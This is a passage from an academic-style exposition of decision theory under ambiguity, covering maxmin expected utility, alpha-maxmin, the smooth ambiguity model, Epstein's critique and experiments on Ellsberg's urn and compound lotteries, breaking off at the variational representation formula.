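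The other new axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if she is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. The maxmin rule satisfies it because it evaluates the mixture under a single prior, and each act does at least as well under that prior as under its own worst one. The remaining axioms are mostly familiar from the argument for certainty equivalents: completeness, transitivity, monotonicity and a form of continuity (if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse). Non-degeneracy rules out only an agent who is indifferent between all acts.

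The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the maxmin formula represents them for some non-constant u and some closed, convex set C. Convex means that C also contains every weighted average of its priors. The proof that the axioms are sufficient goes roughly as follows:

1. Among constant acts, certainty-independence is the full independence axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies u.
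2. Each act has a certainty equivalent, which makes V a function of the utilities the act gives in the various states.
3. Certainty-independence makes V scale and shift along with those utilities. Together with uncertainty aversion, this makes V concave, so its graph is curved like a dome. At every point, the height of a dome is the height of the lowest flat plane resting on top of it.
4. Each such plane is a weighted sum of the utilities. Monotonicity keeps the weights from being negative, and certainty-independence makes them add up to one. The weights are therefore a prior, and V is the lowest expected utility over all these priors.

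The preferences determine the set of priors C exactly, and the utility u except for its zero point and unit. In this sense, C has the same role as the single prior in Savage's theorem.

Uncertainty aversion is harder to accept when mixing does not obviously hedge anything. In *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility and Weak Uncertainty Aversion*, Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) give the example of an urn with red, green, blue and black balls in unknown numbers. One bet pays $105 on red and $95 on green, and another pays $95 on red and $105 on green. A coin toss between them still pays nothing on blue or black, so the main unknown remains, but the axiom requires the agent to like the toss at least as much as either bet. Nakamura and Yanagita also cite experiments in which the same people avoid ambiguity in some choices and seek it in others. They propose requiring a preference for mixing only when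 it is a perfect hedge, such as a coin toss between a bet on red or green and an equal bet on blue or black.

David Schmeidler developed a related model, Choquet expected utility, slightly earlier. It replaces the prior with a capacity, a measure of likelihood in which the values of separate events need not sum to the value of their union. In the urn, black and yellow could each have a capacity of 0 while "black or yellow" has 2/3. To value an act, the agent goes through the states from the best outcome to the worst and weights each outcome by how much its state adds to the capacity of the states before it. If each event's capacity is its lowest possible probability, this gives the same values as the table above. Neither model includes the other, because Choquet expected utility also allows a liking for ambiguity, and some sets of priors do not correspond to any capacity.

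### Soares's coin and the case against the rule

The AI researcher Nate Soares (So8res on the forum LessWrong) discusses an example from a friend he calls Sir Percy, who follows the maxmin rule. A coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Two bets cost $0.50 each, one paying $1.10 on heads and the other $1.10 on tails. Utility equals money in this example.

If heads has a chance of 0.4, the first bet is worth 0.4 × 1.10 − 0.50 = −$0.06. The second is worth the same if heads has a chance of 0.6, so Sir Percy refuses each bet on its own. Together they cost $1.00 and pay $1.10 whichever way the coin lands, so he takes the pair and gains $0.10. No prior fits these choices, because refusing each bet on its own would require heads and tails each to have a probability of at most 0.50/1.10, or about 0.45, and the two probabilities must sum to 1.

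Soares objects that a Bayesian who gives heads a probability of one half expects to gain 5 cents from either bet and will end up richer. Sir Percy replies that he does better in the worst case and still accepts both bets when they are offered together. But if they come one at a time, with no warning of the second, he will reject both and miss a sure 10 cents. He could do better by tossing a fair coin of his own to choose which bet to take. He would then win half the time whatever the bias of the original coin, so the value of this plan under the rule is 0.55 − 0.50 = $0.05. But once his own coin has landed, he holds one of the bets he values at −$0.06, and whether he will then go through with it is a question about dynamic consistency.

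Soares then invents two Bayesians who share Sir Percy's preferences. Paranoid Perry believes that nature picks the coin's bias after he has chosen his bet, and always picks the one that is worst for him, so he maximises his expected utility by refusing each bet on its own but accepting the pair. Cautious Caul believes that every bias from 0.4 to 0.6 is real in some part of the world, each with its own copy of him, and he cares only about the copy with the worst odds.

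Both agents maximise what can fairly be called expected utility, but neither has the kind of representation in Savage's theorem, because Perry's probabilities depend on which act he chooses, and the value Caul places on a sum of money depends on what the same act would have been worth in other states. If changes like Caul's are allowed, any ranking index V can be turned into an expected utility by assigning the utility V(f) to every outcome of an act f, since the average is then V(f) under any prior. So imitating the rule with expected utility does not show that the rule agrees with the standard theory. The imitation is mainly useful for making explicit what someone would have to believe or want to follow the rule for Bayesian reasons.

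Soares thinks that both agents are unreasonable, and that the rule is unreasonable for the same reasons. One of his complaints is that the rule does not make people cautious. He illustrates this with a game involving boxes and drawers, but the example here is simpler and uses some invented figures. An envelope contains either $2 or $10, with unknown odds. A lottery ticket has a known 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of winning $99,400, so its expected value is $4. Sir Percy values the envelope at $2, so he takes the ticket and will almost certainly lose $1,000, even though he would have gained money whichever amount the envelope held.

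A defender can answer that almost nobody's utility is proportional to money over such a range, and that a realistic u would make the ticket unattractive. Soares also thinks people should deal with caution in general through u. But his example still refutes a common argument for the rule. The rule protects the agent against the worst prior in her set, and under that prior she gambles exactly as an expected utility maximiser would.

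Soares also considers a tennis match in which one player would beat the other 99 times in 100, but Perry does not know which. A bookmaker offers him two-to-one odds on the player of his choice. Whichever player he picks, the worst prior gives that player a 1 per cent chance of winning, so Perry refuses. If the match is already over and the set of priors contains the probabilities 0 and 1, he refuses even at a billion to one. Tossing a coin to pick the player helps here too, because it wins half the time and has an expected gain of $0.50 per dollar staked at two to one. Without a coin, the refusal seems as absurd as Soares says.

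He also objects more generally that an agent following the rule treats part of her ignorance as though it were a hostile force and the rest as ordinary odds, with no principled way to draw the line. He allows that overconfident people may find it a useful rule of thumb. For an ideal agent, he would represent all uncertainty with probabilities and all caution with utilities. That answer simply rejects the intuition behind Ellsberg's urn, where the payoffs are already measured in utility and the agent still wants to know her odds.

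### The least favourable prior

Perry's imagined opponent has a precise counterpart in game theory. Take one menu of finitely many acts and let the agent also choose any random mixture of them. The opponent chooses a prior from C to make her expected utility as low as possible. If there are finitely many states and C is closed and convex, the minimax theorem applies, and it makes no difference who chooses first:

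max over f of min over P of E_P[u(f)] = min over P of max over f of E_P[u(f)]

Call this common value v. Let P* be the least favourable prior, the one the opponent picks when choosing first. Under P*, no act on the menu has an expected utility above v. The maxmin choice has an expected utility of at least v under every prior in C, including P*, so its expected utility under P* is exactly v, the highest on the menu. Anybody who sees only this choice can explain it as expected utility maximisation with the prior P*.

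This result requires mixtures. Suppose the menu contains only Black, Yellow and a sure utility of 0.2, and the agent cannot toss a coin to choose between the bets. She takes the sure 0.2 under the maxmin rule. No prior over the urn's colours supports that choice, because black and yellow together have a probability of 2/3, so at least one of the bets is worth 1/3 or more. If she can toss a coin between the two bets, she does so, and the prior that gives each colour 1/3 supports that choice.

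The least favourable prior also depends on the menu. To avoid ties, suppose the prizes for Black and Red-or-Yellow have a utility of 1.1 instead of 1. The agent still chooses Red over Black, which is optimal only if 1.1 × q is at most 1/3, so q can be at most 0.303. She also chooses Black-or-Yellow over Red-or-Yellow, which is optimal only if 1.1 × (1 − q) is at most 2/3, so q must be at least 0.394, and no single prior supports both choices.

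The minimax result is closely related to one in statistics. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, for any statistical procedure, some procedure that is optimal for some prior does at least as well whatever the truth is. A statistician therefore need only consider procedures that are optimal for some prior. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but always chooses as if she maximised it.

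This seems to contradict the example with two menus, but each of Wald's procedures is a complete plan that specifies what to do after every possible observation. Suppose the agent must decide in advance what to take from both menus, and a fair coin will determine which choice counts. Red and Black-or-Yellow together give her ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 0.5. Black and Red-or-Yellow, with the higher prizes, give her ½ × 1.1 × q + ½ × 1.1 × (1 − q) = 0.55 for every q. She now chooses the two bets with unknown odds, and a prior with q = 1/3 supports her whole plan.

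Suppose an asset pays $1 if Soares's coin lands heads. An investor who follows the maxmin rule buys it below $0.40, sells it above $0.60, and does not trade at prices in between. An investor with a single prior and utility linear in money would decline to trade at one price at most. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020) attribute the finding about wide no-trade intervals to James Dow and Sérgio Werlang, who assumed that investors know the price when they trade. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that if investors instead place limit orders, which fix in advance the prices at which they will trade, all their investment behaviour is observationally equivalent to expected utility maximisation. Whether an investor appears to have a single prior can therefore depend on whether she commits to prices in advance.

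### Whether Ellsberg's choices are misplaced suspicion

Perry's belief is false when the urn is already sealed, but it would be sensible in many ordinary situations, because people who offer a bet often know more than the person they offer it to. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that people learn to avoid bets whose odds somebody else could manipulate, and apply the same habit in a laboratory even though nobody there can manipulate the odds. This would explain Ellsberg's choices without a new theory of rational preference.

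A fixed suspicion about the black balls cannot explain both of the usual choices, so the suspicion has to change with the bet. Someone will make both choices if she suspects there are few black balls when she considers Black and few yellow ones when she considers Red-or-Yellow. A sensible person would reason this way if an opponent could fill the urn after hearing her choice.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein support their view with a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, which tested both whether people were averse to ambiguity and whether they could reduce compound lotteries. Reducing a compound lottery means working out the overall odds of a lottery over lotteries when all the probabilities are known. They report that 80 per cent of Halevy's subjects were ambiguity averse, and that 96 per cent of those who reduced compound lotteries correctly were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 per cent of the others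 were averse to it. They infer that people who are good at judging when a habit applies do not make Ellsberg's choices.

The correlation is better evidence that ambiguity aversion goes with trouble over compound odds than that it comes from suspicion of manipulation. Most subjects also mishandled compound lotteries with known probabilities, which nobody can manipulate. The correlation would fit equally well with a theory in which people treat the unknown urn as a lottery over possible urns and dislike having two stages of uncertainty.

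The suspicion account does have the advantage of distinguishing cases that the maxmin rule treats alike. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite Richard Zeckhauser's advice to investors to compare their knowledge with that of the person on the other side of the deal. Unknown odds are a good reason for caution if the seller knows more, and a much weaker one if the seller is equally ignorant. A maxmin agent with the same set of priors in both cases would act the same way. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would count her caution in the second case as an error to correct, like failing to ignore sunk costs.

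### Pessimism and the choice of the set

If C contains every possible mixture, the agent values Black at 0, the same as a bet on a color that isn't in the urn, so she would rather have a sure utility of 0.001. Hardly anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices would go that far, and data on portfolio choices suggest that most people would give up very little to avoid unknown odds.

One reply is to give some weight to the best case as well. This is alpha-maxmin:

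V(f) = α × min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α) × max over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

With α = 1 the formula is the maxmin rule, and with α = 0 the agent judges every act by its best prior. In the urn, Black is worth (1 − α) × 2/3, which is below the 1/3 of Red exactly when α exceeds 1/2. Red-or-Yellow is worth 1 − α × 2/3, which is below the 2/3 of Black-or-Yellow under the same condition. So every α above 1/2 gives Ellsberg's pattern, and at 1/2 the agent is indifferent in both choices. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses the formula for a central planner and argues for it over some rival models because it needs only the set of priors, with no weights or penalties on them.

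It is less clear what α measures. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports a proposal by Thomas Strat to interpret α as the agent's subjective probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. An agent with α = 0.6 would then be a milder version of Perry, who expects the ambiguity to resolve against him with probability 0.6 and in his favour with probability 0.4.

Alpha-maxmin can also make hedging unattractive. Suppose a different urn holds black, yellow and green balls in completely unknown proportions, and α is 0.6. A bet on black is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and so is a bet on yellow. A fair coin toss between the two bets has a worst case of 0, if all the balls are green, and a best case of 1/2, so it is worth 0.2. The agent therefore prefers either bet to the toss, which violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion. It does not violate Nakamura and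 Yanagita's weaker axiom, because the toss loses on green and so is not a perfect hedge. For perfect hedges, any α of at least 1/2 satisfies their axiom.

The other reply to the charge of pessimism is to keep the maxmin rule and make the set smaller. The theorem derives C from the agent's preferences, and C need not include every prior consistent with her information. If she considers only mixtures with 24 to 36 black balls, q ranges from 4/15 to 6/15. A bet on black is then worth 4/15 instead of 0, and she still has Ellsberg's preferences.

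But somebody has to choose the set of plausible probabilities, and it's hard to see why 24 black balls should be plausible and 23 should not. The axioms do not help an agent who has no set yet, just as Savage's axioms do not help one who has no prior. Al-Najjar and Weinstein complain that the theory replaces one subjective prior with a subjective set of priors, which gives a modeller more freedom to fit any behaviour. A range based on reliable statistics would be less arbitrary, though somebody would still have to decide how much confidence to require.

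For bets on Ellsberg's urn, the two replies can imply the same preferences. The maxmin rule with 24 to 36 black balls gives every act the same value as alpha-maxmin with the full range and α = 0.6. An observer who knows all of the agent's preferences over these bets therefore cannot tell whether she has ruled out the extreme mixtures, or considers them all possible and is only moderately averse to ambiguity. Nehring (2016), commenting on Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique, argues more generally that formal inference from behaviour alone cannot establish anything beyond behaviour. He also argues that in models that treat ambiguity aversion as a taste, the aversion tends to obscure the ambiguity itself. In the extreme case, an agent whose set contains only q = 1/3 may have counted the balls, or she may have no idea what is in the urn and not mind the ambiguity.

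## A utility for chances as well as outcomes

In the maxmin rule, the set of priors reflects both what an agent knows and how much she minds not knowing more. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule with a separate component for each. An agent who follows it chooses the act with the highest value of

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

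The inner part, E_π[u(f)], is the expected utility of the act if π is the right prior. As usual, u represents her attitude to risk. The increasing function φ transforms this expected utility, and its shape represents her attitude to ambiguity. The second-order probability μ measures how likely she thinks each prior is to be the right one, so it represents the ambiguity she perceives. V is the average of the transformed expected utilities under μ.

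Suppose she thinks Ellsberg's urn is equally likely to hold no black balls or 60, and φ is the square root.

| Bet | Chance of winning with no black balls | Chance of winning with 60 black balls | V | Equally good known chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 | 0.333 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 0.408 | 0.167 |
| Red-or-Yellow | 1 | 1/3 | 0.789 | 0.622 |
| Black-or-Yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 | 0.667 |

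She therefore has Ellsberg's preferences, and they come from the curvature of φ. If there are no black balls, the chance of winning is 1/3 higher with Red than with Black, and also 1/3 higher with Red-or-Yellow than with Black-or-Yellow. But the square root is steepest near zero, so raising a chance from 0 to 1/3 adds 0.577 to its value, while raising it from 2/3 to 1 adds only 0.184. If there are 60 black balls, Red and Red-or-Yellow each have a chance of 1/3 against their rival's 2/3, so each is worth 0.239 less than its rival. That loss is smaller than Red's gain of 0.577 but larger than Red-or-Yellow's gain of 0.184, so she prefers Red to Black and Black-or-Yellow to Red-or-Yellow.

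If φ is a straight line, she is indifferent in both choices. Red and Black are each worth 1/3 and the other two bets are each worth 2/3, as they would be for someone with a single prior that gives each colour 1/3.

If φ is extremely concave, she behaves almost like a maxmin agent. Klibanoff and colleagues use the function φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity. Black is as good to her as a known chance of 0.279 when α = 1, 0.069 when α = 10, and 0.007 when α = 100. As α increases without bound, this chance approaches 0, the expected utility of Black under the worse of the two priors. Klibanoff and colleagues therefore describe maxmin expected utility as the limiting case of infinite ambiguity aversion. In that limit, μ matters only through which priors it gives positive weight.

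The model also allows for people who worry less about unknown odds when they are better off. In the table, the chance of winning varies by 2/3 for both Black and Red-or-Yellow. Under the square root, she values Black at 0.167 below its average chance of 1/3, but Red-or-Yellow, whose chance is never below 1/3, at only 0.045 below its average. A maxmin agent with the same two priors would value each bet at 1/3 below its average chance, because under certainty-independence her caution cannot depend on how well off she is.

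For very small stakes, an agent with a smooth φ hardly cares about ambiguity, because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance. At any price between $0.40 and $0.60, a maxmin investor does not trade the asset discussed earlier, which pays $1 if Soares's coin lands heads. An investor with a smooth φ and utility linear in money, who thinks biases of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, buys some of the asset at any price below $0.50 and sells some at any price above it.

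This may make the model less accurate as a description of how people choose. Giraud (2014), in *Second order beliefs models of choice under imprecise risk*, cites a portfolio experiment by Ahn and his co-authors in which some subjects kept equal amounts of the two assets with unknown odds. An investor with a smooth φ would buy more of whichever was cheaper. Expected utility did not fit roughly 40 per cent of the subjects well, and Ahn and his co-authors found that a smooth model could not explain the kind of ambiguity aversion they saw in this group. Giraud adds that one experiment is not enough to discard the model.

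### How this can be a single utility

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) derive the formula from three assumptions in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, the working version of the same article. The first is that the agent maximises expected utility when she knows the odds, which gives u. The second is that she also maximises expected utility when she bets on which prior is right, which gives μ and a separate utility function v for these bets. The third is that she considers any ordinary act exactly as good as a particular bet on the priors. If π is right, this bet pays the sure amount she would find as good as the act under π.

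The function φ converts u into v, so it is concave when v is more concave than u. An ambiguity-averse agent is then more risk averse about which prior is right than about lotteries with known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate this with a manager who consults several experts. Her best guess might be that one of them has a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed, but she trusts this guess less than a known 20 per cent chance in a lottery and wants to be more cautious about it.

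So V is an expected utility if we redefine the states and outcomes. The states are the possible mixtures in the urn, and μ is the prior over them. The outcome of a bet in each state is a chance of winning, and φ is the utility function for these chances. The sure-thing principle holds for the mixtures, so if two bets have the same chance of winning when the urn holds no black balls, that mixture doesn't affect which bet is preferred.

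The principle still fails for colours, as it must for anyone with Ellsberg's preferences. Adding the prize on yellow to Red and Black changes their chances of winning by an amount that varies with the mixture, so its effect does not cancel when the two bets are compared. Whether the agent's preferences have an expected-utility representation therefore depends on whether the things she values are prizes or chances of prizes.

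### Bradley on the value of a chance

The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that chances can have diminishing marginal value, as money can, and that this is compatible with Bayesian decision theory. He uses Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to propositions. "My chance of winning is one third" is a proposition, as "I win" is, so the agent can assign it a utility too.

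Consider what such an agent must care about. If she knows that her chance of winning is p, she should expect to win with probability p. The value of having the chance is therefore

p × (value of winning after a chance of p) + (1 − p) × (value of losing after a chance of p)

If winning is always worth 1 and losing is always worth 0, a chance p of winning is worth p, so chances do not have diminishing value. This assumes what Bradley and Stefánsson call chance neutrality, which means that once you know whether you won, you do not care what your chance of winning was. They argue that rationality does not require chance neutrality.

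The square root from the urn shows what giving it up involves. Suppose that winning is always worth 1. For a chance of p to be worth √p, losing after a chance of p must be worth √p/(1 + √p). Losing is then worth 0.366 after a chance of 1/3, 0.449 after a chance of 2/3, and 0 after no chance. With these utilities and equal weight on the two mixtures, the four bets have the values in the table above. An agent who is somewhat consoled by having had a good chance can therefore make Ellsberg's choices while maximising expected utility with a single prior.

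A much smaller consolation also produces the pattern. If losing after a chance of p is worth only 0.01 × p, she still slightly prefers Red to Black and Black-or-Yellow to Red-or-Yellow.

The two accounts agree about Ellsberg's four bets but can disagree about lotteries with known odds and more than one prize. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. The smooth model assumes that she maximises expected utility when she knows the odds, so if the only outcomes are "the daughter gets it" and "the son gets it", she must be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the treat to either child. On Bradley's account, each child's chance of getting the treat may have diminishing marginal value. If the value of each chance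 is its square root, giving the treat to one child is worth √1 + √0 = 1, and tossing a coin is worth √½ + √½ ≈ 1.41.

Bradley's agent can therefore violate the independence axiom even when she knows all the odds. The smooth model keeps the axiom for known odds and attributes Ellsberg's choices to uncertainty about which odds are right. Experiments with a single prize can't distinguish the two models.

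### Whether expected utility still forbids anything

The mother's preferences also fit expected utility if one describes the outcomes more fully. "My daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "my daughter gets the treat because I picked her" are different outcomes, and she may prefer the fair one. The same technique makes Ellsberg's choices fit expected utility if outcomes include how good the odds were. The obvious worry is that it can make any choices fit.

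The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing to go would be cowardly. These preferences seem to go in a circle, which expected utility forbids. The circle disappears if staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, because there are then four options instead of three.

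One can go further and include the chosen act in the description of every outcome. Then no two acts share an outcome, so the sure-thing principle never applies, because it only restricts choices between acts that share outcomes. The triviality charge is that if outcomes may be redescribed without limit, "she maximises expected utility" is compatible with any preferences that have a ranking index. The earlier method of assigning the utility V(f) to every outcome of f is the extreme case.

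Broome replies that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Anyone who counts Maurice's two ways of staying at home as different must then accept that it can be rational to care about the cowardice. If it can't, they are the same outcome, and Maurice's preferences are irrational. The theory again forbids some preferences, but the axioms alone no longer settle which ones, because one also needs a view about which differences matter.

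The difference matters in the mother's case because a child who loses a fair toss has less to complain about than one whose mother simply preferred her sibling. It is less clear that it matters for an urn. Suppose two people bet, lose and get nothing, but one had a 2/3 chance of winning and the other had none. Under the square root, the first person's outcome is nearly half as good as winning, which few people would say about a bet for money. A very small consolation for having had a chance is more plausible. It is enough to explain the usual choices, but it would not explain why someone would pay much to avoid unknown odds.

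Redescription also makes it harder to infer an agent's utilities from her choices. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that give the same outcome in every state. No act can guarantee "I win after having only a one-third chance of winning", because a guaranteed win has a chance of 1. We can still assign this outcome a utility, as in the formula for losing above, but the usual proof does not show that her preferences determine it.

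Including only the chance of winning is a much more limited change than including the act itself, and it does forbid some choices. If the agent values a bet only for the chance of winning it gives her under each possible mixture, and averages these values under a single μ, she cannot make Ellsberg's choices when she bets on the mixture itself. Larry Epstein's objection to the smooth model is about such bets.

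### Epstein's bets on the mixture

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, describes a second urn that determines the contents of the first. With slightly different numbers, and a bag of tickets in place of his second urn, the example is as follows. The bag holds six tickets. Two are marked "even", and each of the other four is marked "black" or "yellow", in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ticket and fills the 90-ball urn accordingly:

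| Ticket drawn | Red balls | Black balls | Yellow balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Black | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Yellow | 30 | 0 | 60 |

You may bet on the colour of a ball from the urn or on the ticket. The bag is like Ellsberg's urn, because a third of the tickets are "even" and you don't know how the rest divide between "black" and "yellow". Someone who dislikes unknown odds should therefore prefer a bet on "even" to a bet on "black", and a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "even or yellow". But if the priors in the smooth model are the three ways of filling the urn, the model assumes that she maximises expected utility when betting on the ticket, so she cannot have these preferences. Epstein sees no reason to treat the bag differently just because it determines what is in the urn. If anything, you know less about the bag, because it might contain no "black" tickets, while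 the overall chance of drawing a black ball is at least 1/9.

Epstein also disputes the claim that μ and φ separate ambiguity from a person's attitude to it. Suppose you learn that the bag contains at least one "black" and one "yellow" ticket. This makes the odds less uncertain, so a bet on a black ball should become more attractive. But he thinks μ should give each kind of ticket a probability of one third before and after the news, by symmetry and because "even" remains one third of the tickets. The smooth model could then explain the change only through φ, which is supposed to be a fixed trait of the person. This matters to economists who estimate φ from choices about urns and then use it to explain stock prices.

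Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein has described the states too coarsely. What the agent doesn't know is how many of the tickets are "black", which can be any number from 0 to 4. A state should specify both the ticket and the ball, and each possible make-up of the bag then gives one prior over these pairs:

| "Black" tickets in the bag | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
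|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "black" ticket | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Chance of a black ball | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

If μ gives the five columns equal weight, both bets win with an average chance of 1/3, but the chances for the ticket are more spread out. If φ is the square root, the bet on a black ball is as good as a known chance of 0.312, and the bet on a "black" ticket is as good as a known chance of 0.252. The agent makes Ellsberg's choices for both the urn and the bag, and she is more cautious about the bag, as Epstein thought she should be. The news that there is at least one ticket of each kind rules out the first and last columns. The known chance equivalent to the bet on a black ball then rises from 0.312 to 0.327, with no change in φ.

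This answers Epstein's argument about separation, at least in his own example, but only partly answers his complaint closely related to the triviality charge. Epstein had expected the reply and argued that it makes the assumption about bets on priors impossible to falsify. Whenever somebody makes Ellsberg's choices in bets on the priors, the modeller can say that what were called priors were really ordinary states and move the priors up a level. For example, a critic could add another bag that determines the tickets in the first one.

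Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the modeller should fix the states before seeing the agent's choices, and should include all the relevant information the agent has. The possible priors are then the probability distributions over those states, and the modeller has no further freedom. They add that bets on priors can be tested wherever the second urn physically exists, and that the model's predictions about ordinary bets can be tested even where it doesn't. Like Broome's restriction on outcomes, their rule keeps the theory from being empty, as long as people really do fix the descriptions for reasons other than the agent's choices.

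Giraud shows that the smooth formula is also nontrivial because, for any fixed φ, one can rescale the prizes in Ellsberg's example to obtain choices that the formula cannot produce. He also derives the formula without bets on priors. He finds that the formula alone does not lead to Epstein's paradox in its original form, but that a slight change to the example brings the paradox back.

Epstein also disagrees with Klibanoff and colleagues about hedging between urns. Suppose two urns contain red and blue balls in unknown proportions, fixed independently. You can bet on red from the first urn, bet on red from the second, or toss a fair coin to choose between the two bets. Epstein considers it natural for an ambiguity-averse person to be indifferent between all three options. Klibanoff and colleagues think she should prefer the coin because it halves her exposure to each urn, just as an investor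 reduces her risk by splitting her money between two independent shares.

If each urn is equally likely to be all red or all blue, and φ is the square root, either bet alone is worth a known chance of 0.25. The coin gives her a chance of 0, ½ or 1, with second-order probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, which is worth a known chance of 0.364. A maxmin agent gives all three options a value of 0, because in the worst case both urns are all blue. The argument for diversification seems good, provided the urns' contents are independent. Klibanoff and colleagues also cite an experiment by Robin Cubitt, Gijs van de Kuilen and Mukerji, which found that ambiguity-averse people tend to prefer the mixed bet.

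### Whether ambiguity-averse people miscalculate compound odds

A smooth agent with a curved φ does not multiply μ by π to get one overall probability. If she did, she would give Black a probability of 1/3 and be indifferent between it and Red. Someone who knows both sets of odds but does not multiply them seems to have made a mistake, so if ambiguity aversion always goes with this mistake, it is harder to defend as reasonable. Uzi Segal explained ambiguity aversion this way in 1987, by assuming that people treat an unknown urn as a lottery over lotteries and don't work out the overall odds.

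Epstein thinks the smooth model has the same problem. He imagines that somebody tells the agent the exact contents of the bag, and that they match her μ. On his reading, she has no reason to change μ, so she still treats the bet on black as worse than a known chance of 1/3. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that once she knows the contents of the bag, only one column of the table remains possible, so she maximises expected utility. Giraud agrees that the model does not force her to miscalculate, because an agent may treat odds she knows to be right differently from identical odds that are only her opinion.

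Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, reported the experiment that Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite in support of their view. His 142 subjects could bet on either colour in each of four urns, all containing ten red or black balls:

- Urn 1 held five of each colour.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mixture.
- In urn 3, a ticket drawn from eleven, numbered 0 to 10, determined the number of red balls.
- Urn 4 was all red or all black, with equal chances.

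The overall chance of winning is one half for urns 1, 3 and 4. Subjects stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, under a procedure designed to make honesty their best strategy. Halevy counted a subject as ambiguity neutral if she set the same price for bets on urns 1 and 2, and as reducing compound lotteries if she set the same price for bets on urns 1, 3 and 4.

In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) ran a similar test with 115 students, two-ball urns and a €50 prize. They added a bet that imitated the way they had filled the unknown urn, but started with known numbers of balls.

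| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced compound lotteries, ambiguity neutral | 22 | 13 |
| Reduced compound lotteries, not neutral | 1 | 4 |
| Did not reduce, ambiguity neutral | 6 | 17 |
| Did not reduce, not neutral | 113 | 81 |

The association was strong in both experiments, but much closer to perfect in Halevy's. Only 1 of his 23 subjects who reduced compound lotteries cared about ambiguity, compared with 4 of 17 in the later experiment. Of his 28 ambiguity-neutral subjects, 6 failed to reduce compound lotteries, compared with 17 of 30 in the later experiment. Al-Najjar and Weinstein put ambiguity aversion in Halevy's data at 80 per cent, but that is the share of subjects who priced the two urns differently, including some who preferred the unknown urn.

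The four exceptions in the later experiment were all ambiguity averse, and all were among the 75 students from an elite engineering school rather than the 40 from other fields. Only 20 per cent of the engineers were ambiguity neutral, against 37.5 per cent of the others, so mathematical training did not seem to make people neutral. This is evidence against explaining ambiguity aversion as poor arithmetic, but there were only four exceptions, and the difference between 1 in 23 and 4 in 17 is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

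Random errors also affect these counts. A subject who misjudges her price for urn 1 will usually fail both tests, because both use that price. Some of the association could therefore appear even if the two attitudes were unrelated. Errors can also explain why some of the 17 neutral subjects did not reduce, since neutrality required two equal prices and reduction in the later experiment required four equal prices.

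Subjects who fail to reduce compound lotteries fail in different ways. In Segal's theory, an ambiguity-averse person is indifferent between urns 1 and 4 and likes urn 3 less. Somebody who applied φ to the known odds of the tickets would instead prefer urn 1 to urn 3 and urn 3 to urn 4. If φ is the square root, urns 1, 3 and 4 are worth known chances of 0.5, 0.417 and 0.25 to that person. Halevy found both patterns about equally often. Evren (2017) reports in *Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse* that 40 per cent of Halevy's subjects behaved as Segal's theory predicts.

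Teaching people to calculate the odds is a more direct test. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that Halevy did this in later work, and that 20 to 30 per cent of subjects still cared about ambiguity afterwards. *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, a 2016 experiment with students and policy makers, found that most of them reduced compound lotteries when the odds were known and simple enough. Attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely related to how people treated a second layer of uncertainty when that layer was subjective. The smooth model would predict this if φ applies to an agent's own opinions about the odds and not to odds that somebody has told her.

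## A penalty for distance from a trusted model

The maxmin rule needs a sharp boundary around the set of priors, so a mixture with 24 black balls may count fully and one with 23 not at all. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replaced the boundary with a cost that can rise gradually. An agent who follows their rule chooses the act with the highest value of

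V(f) = min over P of ( E_P[u(f)] + c(P) )

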